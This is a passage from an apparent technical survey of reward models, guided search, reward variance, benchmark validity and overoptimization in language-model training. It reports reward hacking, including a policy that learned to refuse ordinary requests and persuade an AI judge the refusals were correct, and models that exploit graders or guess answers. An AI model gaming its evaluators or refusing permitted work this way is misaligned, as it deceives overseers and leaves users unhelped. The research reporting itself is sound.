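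| Particle method | 57.5% | 15,045 | 288 |
| Random selection of steps using both scores, then a vote | 63.1% | 15,179 | 290 |

The last row shows the paper's own method. It accepts each proposed step with a probability that depends on the step's correctness and the chance of success from there, and proposes another if it rejects the first. After five rejections, it chooses among the rejected steps at random, favouring those with better scores. It generates five solutions this way and chooses the answer by vote.

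What the score measured mattered more than the search procedure. Beam search was 12.7 points more accurate when the score estimated the chance of success rather than the correctness of each step. The best steering method had a modest advantage of 3.7 points over scoring complete answers and used about 15% more computation, while the particle method did slightly worse than scoring complete answers. The scoring models used most of the computation, so the plain majority vote could have used over a hundred more answers with the same amount of computation.

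Beam search performed well on MATH, the benchmark closest to the scorers' training data, but widening the beam eventually lowered accuracy on harder mathematics and on science questions. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) also describes overestimated scores as a problem on unfamiliar tasks, and reports better results from lowering uncertain scores.

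### DeepSeek's failed attempts

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek tried both process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search while developing its reasoning model, and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts the problems with process rewards. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step or judge whether an intermediate step is correct. The policy also learned to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model complicated the procedure.

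The developers divided solutions into steps and used a value model to guide tree search. They planned to train both the language model and the value model on the results, as AlphaZero had done for chess. But text has vastly more possible continuations than a chess position has moves. The value model affected every step and was hard to train well, so the system couldn't keep improving itself.

These failures are evidence against using the methods in large-scale training, where a policy has many updates in which to find a scorer's weaknesses. They are weaker evidence against using the methods while a model is answering. *DeepSeek-R1* itself describes process reward models as good at reranking responses and helpful in guided search. The value model that Wang and colleagues trained also avoids the first difficulty, defining a step, because it scores tokens.

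### How small errors compound

Even a fairly accurate value model can steer a long response badly. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example using the same strings of a, b and c. Suppose the scores are exact, except that they are 10% too high whenever the latest letter is a. The software should choose a and b equally often, but it chooses a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%. Because the error affects every choice, a string of 10,000 letters contains about 5,238 a's instead of 5,000. The standard deviation is 50, so the correct distribution would almost never produce a string with that many a's.

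Errors don't accumulate in this way if the scores are consistent, meaning each score equals the average of the scores one token later. Training a network to predict values separately at each position doesn't guarantee that its scores meet this condition exactly.

Another of their examples suggests a remedy. If the scores lag one token behind, they don't help choose the next token, but they do show whether the previous one was a mistake. Software can use this information only if it can go back and change tokens it has already written.

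### Backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, a method that can delete tokens as well as add them. At each step, it gives every possible next token a weight equal to the token's base probability times the score of the text with that token added. It gives deleting the last token a weight equal to the score of the current text. It then picks one of these moves at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

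After the costs opening in the business-plan example, the weight for going back is 9,495. The weights for the two endings, 0.9 × 8,103 and 0.1 × 22,026, also add up to 9,495, so the software goes back half the time. If a faulty scorer doubles the score of this opening, the software chooses the opening more often but also goes back from it two thirds of the time. In the long run the two effects cancel exactly, and the finished reviews still appear in the right proportions.

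Errors in the partial scores therefore slow the process without changing the distribution it reaches. If every partial score is within a fixed factor of the exact W, and the final rewards are exact, VGB gets as close as desired to the tilted distribution. The number of moves grows roughly with the cube of the response's length, or its square in a modified version. This is far better than the exponential growth that a search through complete responses can require, but it is still a lot of computation for a response of thousands of tokens. If the scores are accurate only on average, the guarantee is weaker and the computation grows faster. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) found the same trade-off with a related method for continuous data. With faulty scores, that method came close to the accuracy it had with exact scores, but only after returning to a finished sample 32,768 times.

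The tests on language were small. When a 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote test cases for Python code, VGB matched the target distribution of lengths better than token-by-token steering did, but not the distribution of data types. When the same model had to write sentences without the letter e, an AI judge found VGB's sentences more coherent. Most of the benefits required extra computation, and the experiments didn't include long mathematical reasoning.

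Backtracking also corrects only for errors in the scores of unfinished text. If the final score is a proxy reward, VGB converges to the distribution tilted by that proxy. In the business-plan example, 20% of the reviews would still be flattering but wrong.

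## What makes a reward model a good guide

The result of any search method depends on the reward model, which can be good in one respect and poor in another.

### Accuracy, calibration, spread and the top of the ranking

Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the better response the higher score. It is the usual measure because it requires only comparisons, not the true reward of any response. (Sriraman and Block's disagreement rate is the same idea, counted as errors.)

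A reward model is calibrated if the sizes of its score differences correctly predict how often annotators choose the higher-scoring response. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 1.0 predicts that they will choose it 73% of the time. Tripling every score raises that prediction to 95% but leaves accuracy unchanged. A reward model that gives every response the same score predicts 50% for every pair, which is perfectly calibrated if the pairs appear in random order but useless for choosing between responses.

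Two other properties depend on the policy: how widely scores spread among the responses it writes, and whether the few highest-scoring responses deserve their scores. The business-plan example shows how far these properties can differ from accuracy. The original reward model appears below with two alternatives. Accuracy is measured on pairs of reviews of different kinds, drawn from the base model.

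| Reward model | Ordinary | Excellent | Flattering but wrong | Accuracy | True reward, best-of-1,000 | True reward, tilting with β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 89% | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Top two scores swapped | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 90% | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Right order, tiny gaps | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.499 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.54 |

Swapping the top two scores changes the accuracy by only one point, because just 1% of the pairs contain an excellent review and a flattering one, but it completely changes the outcome of a hard search. The reward model with tiny gaps between its scores is ideal for best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores, but tilting the policy by those scores barely changes it.

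Only differences in score between responses to the same prompt help a search. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open chat model, used a public reward model that typically gave both responses in a pair high positive scores in one dataset and negative scores in another. Even in the second dataset, the chosen responses scored higher on average than the rejected ones.

### Scoring every one-token response

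Nobody can list the responses that a reward model ranks highest among all possible ones, unless the responses are very short. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten public reward models to score every possible one-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model's vocabulary had about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

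Reward models that rank near each other on a leaderboard scored words quite differently. Two came from the same developer but were built on different language models. The one built on Gemma 2 gave high scores to "love", "wonder", "hope" and "sonder", the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The one built on Llama 3.2 scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based one gave them mostly to fragments of computer code. But "homosexuals" came second from the bottom, below "jihadists".

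Christian and colleagues suspect that reward models learned to penalize words for minority groups because those words appear mostly in the rejected responses in training pairs about harmful content. If so, the penalty has a reasonable origin but is wrong in a new context. They also found signs that reward models inherit tendencies from the language models they are built on. In eight of the ten reward models, more common words scored higher, and in five this remained true after controlling for how positive the words were.

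All ten reward models gave most tokens low scores and a few tokens far higher ones. A few answers, including "sonder" and the non-committal "depends", scored well both when the question was about the best thing ever and when it was about the *worst*. A search is likely to select answers that score well on opposite questions. However, one-word answers are very unlike the responses that annotators compare, so the exact rankings may be a poor guide to how the same models judge a paragraph.

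### Why training needs a spread of scores

In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the push towards a response is proportional to its probability times the difference between its score and the policy's average score. If all the responses the policy is likely to write have nearly the same score, every push is close to zero. The objective is then flat, meaning that a small change to the policy hardly changes the average reward, so training gets little signal about how to improve the policy.

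Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure the spread by the reward variance:

variance = average of (r(y) − mean score)², over responses y drawn from the current policy

The time training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount provably grows at least as fast as 1/variance^(1/3), so cutting the reward variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. This holds for both the true reward and the proxy, however accurate the reward model is. The proof rules out a slow start followed by a sudden acceleration by showing that when the variance is low, the gradient is small and can grow only slowly.

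A reward model can be a good guide even when its accuracy is close to zero. Suppose it gives one good response a far higher score than everything else and ranks all the others backwards. It gets nearly every pair wrong, but the policy quickly learns to produce the good response, as long as that response was not too rare at the start. This argument assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each response.

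The same reasoning shows why no reward model is best for every policy. One reward model might give high scores only to reviews that recalculate the costs in a table, and another only to reviews that explain the mistake in words, even though both kinds of review are excellent. A policy that never writes tables gets almost the same score for everything from the first reward model, so it learns almost nothing from it, but it can learn from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that writes only tables.

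In the main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same prompt. A public reward model called ArmoRM served as the true reward. They trained five proxies on its judgments, varying how many of the comparisons were between the policy's own responses. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' responses. They also compressed the gaps in the true reward without changing its order. The table leaves out two of the five proxies, which fell in between:

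| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proxy, all comparisons from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, none from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, gaps compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

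Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on one proxy even worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, including one designed to be accurate but slow to raise the true reward, so the negative correlation with accuracy may not be typical.

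Accuracy mattered more as training went on. With the proxies, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall. Policies trained with accurate reward models also usually reached a given true reward at a lower KL divergence. In a second experiment with four public reward models and several policies, the best reward model depended on the policy. One of the four had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised its score the most, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward didn't rise correspondingly.

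A developer can undo a uniform compression of the scores by multiplying them all by a constant, and GRPO does something similar when it divides by the group's standard deviation. For this reason, Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Rescaling also magnifies noise, so it doesn't help if the reward model can't distinguish between the policy's responses.

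### Errors that slow training and errors that speed it up

In a later paper from the same group, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) examine which mistakes matter. They start from the same rule, that the push on a response is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.001, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.1, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average is about −0.82. The push towards the mediocre response is 89 times as strong as the push towards the best one because the policy writes the mediocre one more often. Once the policy writes little except the mediocre response, the average approaches 0.8, the best response is almost never written, and training can stall for an arbitrarily long time.

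If the reward model wrongly gave the mediocre response −1, the error would help, because the policy would move straight to the best response. A wrong score is harmless if it is still below the policy's average, since the response would lose probability anyway. Errors on very rare responses also make little difference over a limited period of training, but they can affect best-of-N, which will find those responses with enough samples. Giving a bad response a top score is obviously harmful, but so is giving a middling score to a bad response that the policy writes often.

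The proofs treat one prompt at a time and assume exact gradients, but the predicted stall also appeared in an experiment with real models. A 1.7-billion-parameter model had to satisfy two constraints in each response, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other, the model could end up learning only the easy one if it got half the reward for each, but it learned both when it was rewarded only for satisfying both. In some other cases, partial credit worked and all-or-nothing rewards failed, so neither design always works.

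### How well benchmark scores predict results

Training a policy to test a reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers use benchmarks. The first widely used one, *RewardBench* (2024), consists of prompts that each have a chosen and a rejected response. A reward model's score is how often it rates the chosen response higher.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether such scores predict how well a reward model works in training. They used nine reward models to choose training pairs from Llama 3.1 8B's own responses, then trained a copy of the model on each set with DPO. Users of a public site compared the copies, casting 12,190 votes. Accuracy on a separate set of 16,038 human comparisons was the best predictor of the results, with a correlation of 0.77. *RewardBench* scores correlated negatively with the results. The nine reward models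 had been popular, high-scoring entries on that benchmark, so there may have been little real difference between them for it to measure.

Four of the nine trained copies ended slightly below the untrained model, including the one trained with the largest reward model (340 billion parameters). The best copy gained 38 points on an Elo-style scale, or about a 55% win rate against the original. With only nine reward models, the true correlation behind the measured 0.77 could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues, who called their benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), found that a reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the outcome slightly better than its average score, perhaps because training exploits any weak area.

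The strongest evidence for benchmarks concerns best-of-N. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test of 1,865 mostly new prompts, in which the reward model usually has to pick the one good response out of four. One part tests something close to calibration, using prompts such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 results on seven sets of tasks.

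The same benchmark was much less useful for predicting the results of training. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5 all produced about equally good policies, which scored near the 60.3 that DPO had reached on the same preference data. Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave worse results. These were built on a model from outside the policy's family, or trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model rather than download the reward model itself.

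We would expect this from the theory. Best-of-16 only requires the reward model to rank samples from a fixed policy correctly, which is nearly what the benchmark measures. Training also depends on the spread of scores, and it moves the policy away from the responses used to test the reward model.

The studies from 2026 are less encouraging. Shang and colleagues trained four policies with 13 reward models each. They measured the reward models' accuracy on the training prompts, yet its correlation with the gain in true reward was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. Ignoring the mistakes that their theory counts as harmless usually raised the correlation, but it stayed below 0.4. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks that test whether a reward model can follow an individual user's preferences. Their rank correlations with later results were between 0.09 and 0.26 for best-of-N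 and between 0.03 and 0.37 for PPO. So the figure of 0.87 doesn't hold for every kind of preference.

Testing a reward model on the policy's own samples seems more promising. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, looked at what happens when a developer modifies a reward model, for instance to stop it favouring bulleted lists. They sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts, scored them with the old and new reward models, and used a simple rule:

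change in a feature ≈ constant × covariance(feature, new score − old score)

If modifying the reward model raises the scores of responses with more headers more than those of other responses to the same prompt, the policy should learn to write more headers. This rule was used to forecast the results of 54 training runs before they began. Excluding two modifications that made responses run to the length limit, it explained 82% of the changes in formatting and length after 200 steps. It also ranked the modifications almost perfectly by how much they widened the gap between the proxy and two stronger reward models, but only for about 30 steps, because a forecast based on one policy's samples becomes outdated as the policy changes. By step 200, the order had reversed for the artificial modifications, though not for real upgrades.

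### Judges that write out their reasoning

An ordinary reward model produces a number directly, while a generative one is a language model that writes an assessment, often after reasoning at length, before giving its verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that ordinary reward models were more accurate than generative ones at 7 or 8 billion parameters but gained little from growing to 70 billion, whereas generative ones improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion.

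A more accurate reward model doesn't guarantee better training. *R-Align* (2026) describes two generative judges with similar scores on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily during training with either judge, but one policy kept improving on outside tests and the other collapsed.

The most detailed study is by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold judge, and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some gave a score at once and others reasoned first. They measured agreement with the gold judge on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance, then trained policies with GRPO:

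| Judge used for training | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score late in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4 billion, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8 billion, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Rose |

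Agreement didn't separate the judges that worked from those that didn't, but the length of their reasoning made a difference. Policies trained with a judge that wrote about 1,000 tokens per score got higher gold scores than policies trained with one that wrote about 40, but the judge with longer reasoning needed as many GPUs as the policy.

When the researchers read the responses, they found that one policy, trained from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had learned to refuse ordinary requests and persuade the judge that refusing was correct. It did this in all of the more than 100 responses they inspected. The trick worked on the gold judge, even after the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to warn against it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a well-known public benchmark, where the policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, just below OpenAI's o3. The reasoning judges had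 copied the gold judge well enough for the policy to find a weakness that both shared. This is a serious problem for every experiment that uses a larger model as the true reward, because the gold score can rise while the responses become worthless.

### Rubrics and programs that check answers

Rubrics help most when the judge has had no special training. In the study by Liu and colleagues, rubrics written by the gold judge raised an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, but they raised a trained judge's agreement by only about two points. As the table shows, the policy still learned to exploit the trained judge.

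When a response has to meet several requirements, a developer may use a separate checker for each. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, describe a problem with testing such checkers on the policy's latest responses. Suppose a mathematical answer must be correct and appear in a box. A natural test of the box checker is to measure how often it scores a fully successful response above a failed one, counting ties as half. A perfect box checker gets 1 − q/2, where q is the share of failed responses that have a box. Once the policy has learned to use boxes, nearly all its remaining failures are wrong answers in boxes, so q is close to 1 and the perfect checker gets close to 0.5, which is no better than chance.

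On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, training raised the share of boxed answers from 42% to 98%. The learned box checker's test result fell from 0.92 to 0.51, although it could still recognise unboxed answers almost perfectly. A developer who saw only the falling result might retrain the checker on the latest responses, which contain hardly any unboxed answers. In a separate test on electrocardiogram data, such retraining made a checker worse and led to more violations. The remedy is to test each checker on responses that break its requirement and to keep such responses in its training data.

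Programs that check final answers avoid the problem of persuasion, but they have other flaws. Shang and colleagues point out that mathematical checkers can misread an answer's format and usually ignore the steps before it, and that software tests are never complete. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes models that answer hard science questions correctly by guessing and then verifying the guess, rather than deriving the answer. The paper conjectures that reinforcement learning encourages this because checking only the final answer rewards both methods equally.

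These programs can also be accurate and still give the policy little or nothing to learn from. If a policy solves a problem with probability p, a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at p = 0.001. GRPO's stalled groups, in which all eight answers are wrong, are the extreme case of a flat objective.

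## What happens when search outruns the reward model

In the business-plan example, the reward model scores flattering reviews above excellent ones, but the base model writes a flattering review only once in a hundred draws. A light search therefore rarely meets the mistake, and a hard search almost always does. Best-of-N returns an excellent review (worth 1) with probability 0.99^N − 0.90^N and an ordinary one (worth 0.5) with probability 0.90^N. Flattering reviews are worth nothing, so:

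mean true reward = (0.99^N − 0.90^N) + 0.5 × 0.90^N = 0.99^N − 0.5 × 0.90^N

| Search | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Best-of-17 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Best-of-64 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Best-of-256 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Tilting, β = 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Tilting, β = 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Tilting, β = 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Tilting, β = 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.06 |

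With either method, the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward rises and then falls. With best-of-N, the true reward peaks at 17 samples, and from 62 samples onwards the user would be better off with a single draw from the base model. Adding one sample to a batch of N changes the mean true reward by 0.05 × 0.90^N − 0.01 × 0.99^N. The positive term shrinks by 10% with each sample, because fewer batches still lack an excellent review, while the negative term shrinks by only 1%. The two terms are equal when 1.1^N = 5, just below N = 17, which is why the peak is there.

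The stage after the peak is overoptimization, an instance of Goodhart's law, which is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The proxy already overstates the true reward by 0.09 at N = 17, well before the peak, so a gap between the two doesn't by itself mean that the search has gone too far. Developers can't locate the peak from proxy scores alone.

### The decline with human judges

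Researchers saw this pattern in some of the earliest work on language models and human feedback. Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarization policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty from strong to weak, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, people's preference for them fell further below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences. In best-of-N selection, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE, a word-overlap measure, than with a reward model.

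*AlpacaFarm* (2023) repeated the experiment for general instructions, with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and crowdworkers' preferences. With longer PPO training or more best-of-N samples, the win rate as judged by people rose and then fell. The same happened with simulated preferences from a pool of 13 AI annotators when the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels at random. But when a single GPT-4 prompt supplied all the preferences, the win rate didn't fall, although that prompt's labels matched the majority of human annotators about as often as another person's did (65% against 66%).

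The difference may lie in how consistent the labels were. A single annotation differed from the majority of three 35% of the time for people, 43% for the noisy pool and only 10% for the single GPT-4 prompt. Noisy labels produce a worse reward model, which search can exploit sooner. This could reasonably explain part of the effect, but noise can't be necessary for a decline, because a 2022 experiment found one with perfectly consistent labels. Even a hard search did not undo all the progress in this case. Best-of-1,024 won 50.7% of human comparisons with an older OpenAI model, while the policy it sampled from won 44.3%.

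### Measuring the curve with a gold reward model

Mapping the whole curve with human judges would take an enormous number of comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a gold model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They labelled the response it scored higher in each of 100,000 pairs as preferred, held back a tenth of the pairs for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they searched against each proxy, using best-of-N or PPO with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, and recorded the gold score throughout.

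They plotted the results against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Two simple curves fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-N: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

Here a describes how quickly the true reward rises at first, and b how strongly overoptimization pulls it down. Both have to be fitted separately for each method and each proxy. The researchers found the formulas by trial and error, not from a theory, and the one for reinforcement learning can't be right for very small d, where its slope becomes infinite. But the best-of-N formula, which they chose after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), correctly predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats).

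The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. If the gold score peaked at best-of-54, which is 3 nats from the base model, the gain would fall to zero at 12 nats, or about 440,000 samples. For reinforcement learning, the KL divergence increases by a factor of e², or about 7.4, between the peak and zero. The decline in the business-plan example is far steeper because the proxy ranks a worthless kind of response above everything else. The real proxies' errors, averaged over many prompts, were less extreme.

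On a single prompt, the gold score can fall and then rise again as the number of samples grows. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter proxy chose "A sponge" as the best of 10 responses. With 100 to 1,000 samples, it chose a sentence about a tornado, which had a far higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but a far lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). With 30,000 samples, it chose a definition of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, so the gold model also rated a wrong answer above the right one. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is that a gold model can't measure how far the labels are from what people want.

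### What moves the peak

Larger proxies did predictably better. With best-of-N, both a and b changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. With reinforcement learning, the same value of a fitted proxies of every size and only b shrank as they grew, so a larger reward model didn't speed up the early gains, but it let the policy go further before the gold score fell.

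More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced its decline, though Gao and colleagues found no equally simple formula for this effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same data four times made no difference.

A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from the search, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between its proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. This is weak evidence that a more capable policy doesn't necessarily exploit a reward model sooner, as it comes from only two sizes. Neither policy was capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and the researchers warn that their curves may not hold for policies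 that are.

Reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-N did to produce the same gain or the same loss. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare search pressure between methods. Some changes to a policy increase KL divergence without affecting any reward, and a small, well-aimed change can affect reward greatly. The two methods looked much more alike when compared at the same proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

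Perhaps the most surprising result is that the KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. In theory, the penalty leads to the policy with the highest proxy reward for its divergence, and a stronger penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence. But otherwise the penalty only made the policy settle closer to its starting point, much as stopping the training early would have done. Gao and colleagues therefore ran all their other reinforcement learning experiments without the penalty. They had also seen signs that this result depends on the training settings, and PPO's own limit on each update restrained the policy in every run, so the result doesn't show that KL penalties are useless.

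As a rough estimate, their formula also predicts that covering the same distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would increase the gain by b × d × log k. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round add up, but they tested neither assumption.

### More recent results, with and without a decline

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports the same pattern in a language model trained on legal reasoning with GRPO. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen by 43 percentage points, and the model's answers contained more citations, more legal jargon and 86 more words on average.

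A decline isn't inevitable, however. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined best-of-N with 65 combinations of task and learned reward model, using tasks whose answers a program could check. Declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. The study used only 32 responses per prompt, so it would have missed a decline that starts with more responses. Whether and when a decline starts depends on the reward model's errors at the very top of its score range.

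### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

DPO has no separate proxy score for the policy to inflate, but it can still overoptimize. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which each apply a different loss to the same implied rewards. They tried seven values of β for each method and had GPT-4 judge the summaries against human-written ones.

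The win rate again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When β was small, which let the policy move far from the base model, the summaries were best after a quarter of one pass through the data and got worse with further training. A developer who trains for a full pass, as is common, would miss the best policy. The smallest model moved furthest and started to decline almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to decline. With IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the two responses rather than an ever larger one, the largest model declined little or not at all.

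The curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with the win rate in place of the gold score. The agreement is striking because the two procedures are quite different. But it isn't strong evidence for that formula, because a quadratic curve in d, which had fitted best-of-N, did about equally well.

DPO tends to make responses longer, but correcting for length changed the course of the decline without preventing it. Developers also could not detect the decline from the usual training statistics. Among models of the same size, the accuracy of the implied rewards in predicting human preferences had no clear relationship with the quality of the summaries.

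The underlying problem is that the comparisons don't fully determine the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. One annotator prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. If the base model gives A and B equal probabilities, the DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probabilities. This is true of a policy that gives A and B 0.5 each, but also of one that gives them 0.001 each and C the remaining 0.998, even if C is nonsense.

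Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so probability can drift to many responses outside the data. Rafailov and colleagues observed this in a small artificial problem with a single comparison between two sequences. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data, and the probabilities of both sequences in the comparison fell.

According to *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), DPO can still leave a model worse than it was before training, and several variants are designed to be more pessimistic to prevent this.

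### How much improvement the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues left open how the best achievable result depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) offer an answer in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward grows roughly as the smaller of √K and √(log M).

This result comes from a deliberately simple model. The true rewards of a large stock of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is suitable for a given prompt with probability p. The base policy picks a suitable response without knowing any rewards. Someone then compares M pairs of responses, chosen in advance, and a new policy can use the results.

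The limit from K follows from the result behind tilting, that no policy can raise its average reward minus β × KL above β log Z. The proof takes three steps:

1. Set β = 1 and use t × (true reward − mean reward) as the reward, where t is any positive number. The result then says that t × gain − K is at most the logarithm of the average of exp(t × (true reward − mean reward)) over the base policy's responses.
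2. For normally distributed rewards, that average is exp(t²σ²/2). Rearranging gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.
3. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where each of its two terms equals σ√(K/2). Therefore gain ≤ σ√(2K).

This limit holds even for a perfect reward model.

The limit from M concerns what the comparisons can reveal. Nobody has any information about a response that appears in no comparison, so on average it is worth only the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average no more than 2pM of them suit the prompt. The most a policy could do is find the best of these, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean. Together the two limits give:

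gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can achieve at least 1/√2 of the upper limit when K and M are large. The policy takes about √(2M) responses and compares every pair, which uses up the M comparisons and ranks the whole set. It then picks the highest-ranked suitable response, or the highest-ranked of a random few if K is small. The same bound holds if the labels are noisy in the way the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, because each response takes part in many comparisons and the noise averages out.

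The formula suggests that developers should let K grow with log(pM). For best-of-N, where K is close to log N − 1, this means raising N roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The formula also implies diminishing returns from additional data. If p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling from 3.8σ to 5.2σ, an increase of 37% for 500 times the data. If p = 0.01, the ceiling rises from 2.3σ to 4.2σ. Nobody knows the right p for a real dataset, so the formula describes the shape of the relationship, but developers can't use it to choose N.

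The ceiling doesn't explain the decline either, because it levels off as K increases but never comes down. In the construction that comes close to the ceiling, the proxy reward is the average true reward given the information in the comparisons. Mean proxy reward and mean true reward are then equal for every policy, so searching harder can't do any harm, but trained reward models lack this property.

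To test the predicted dependence on M, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3.3 as the gold standard. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot arena, and the gold model labeled 300 pairs per prompt. The researchers trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then ran best-of-N with each proxy at many values of N, using 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest mean gold reward each proxy reached.

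They then checked which function of M best described these peaks. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each function explains, for four of their ten settings:

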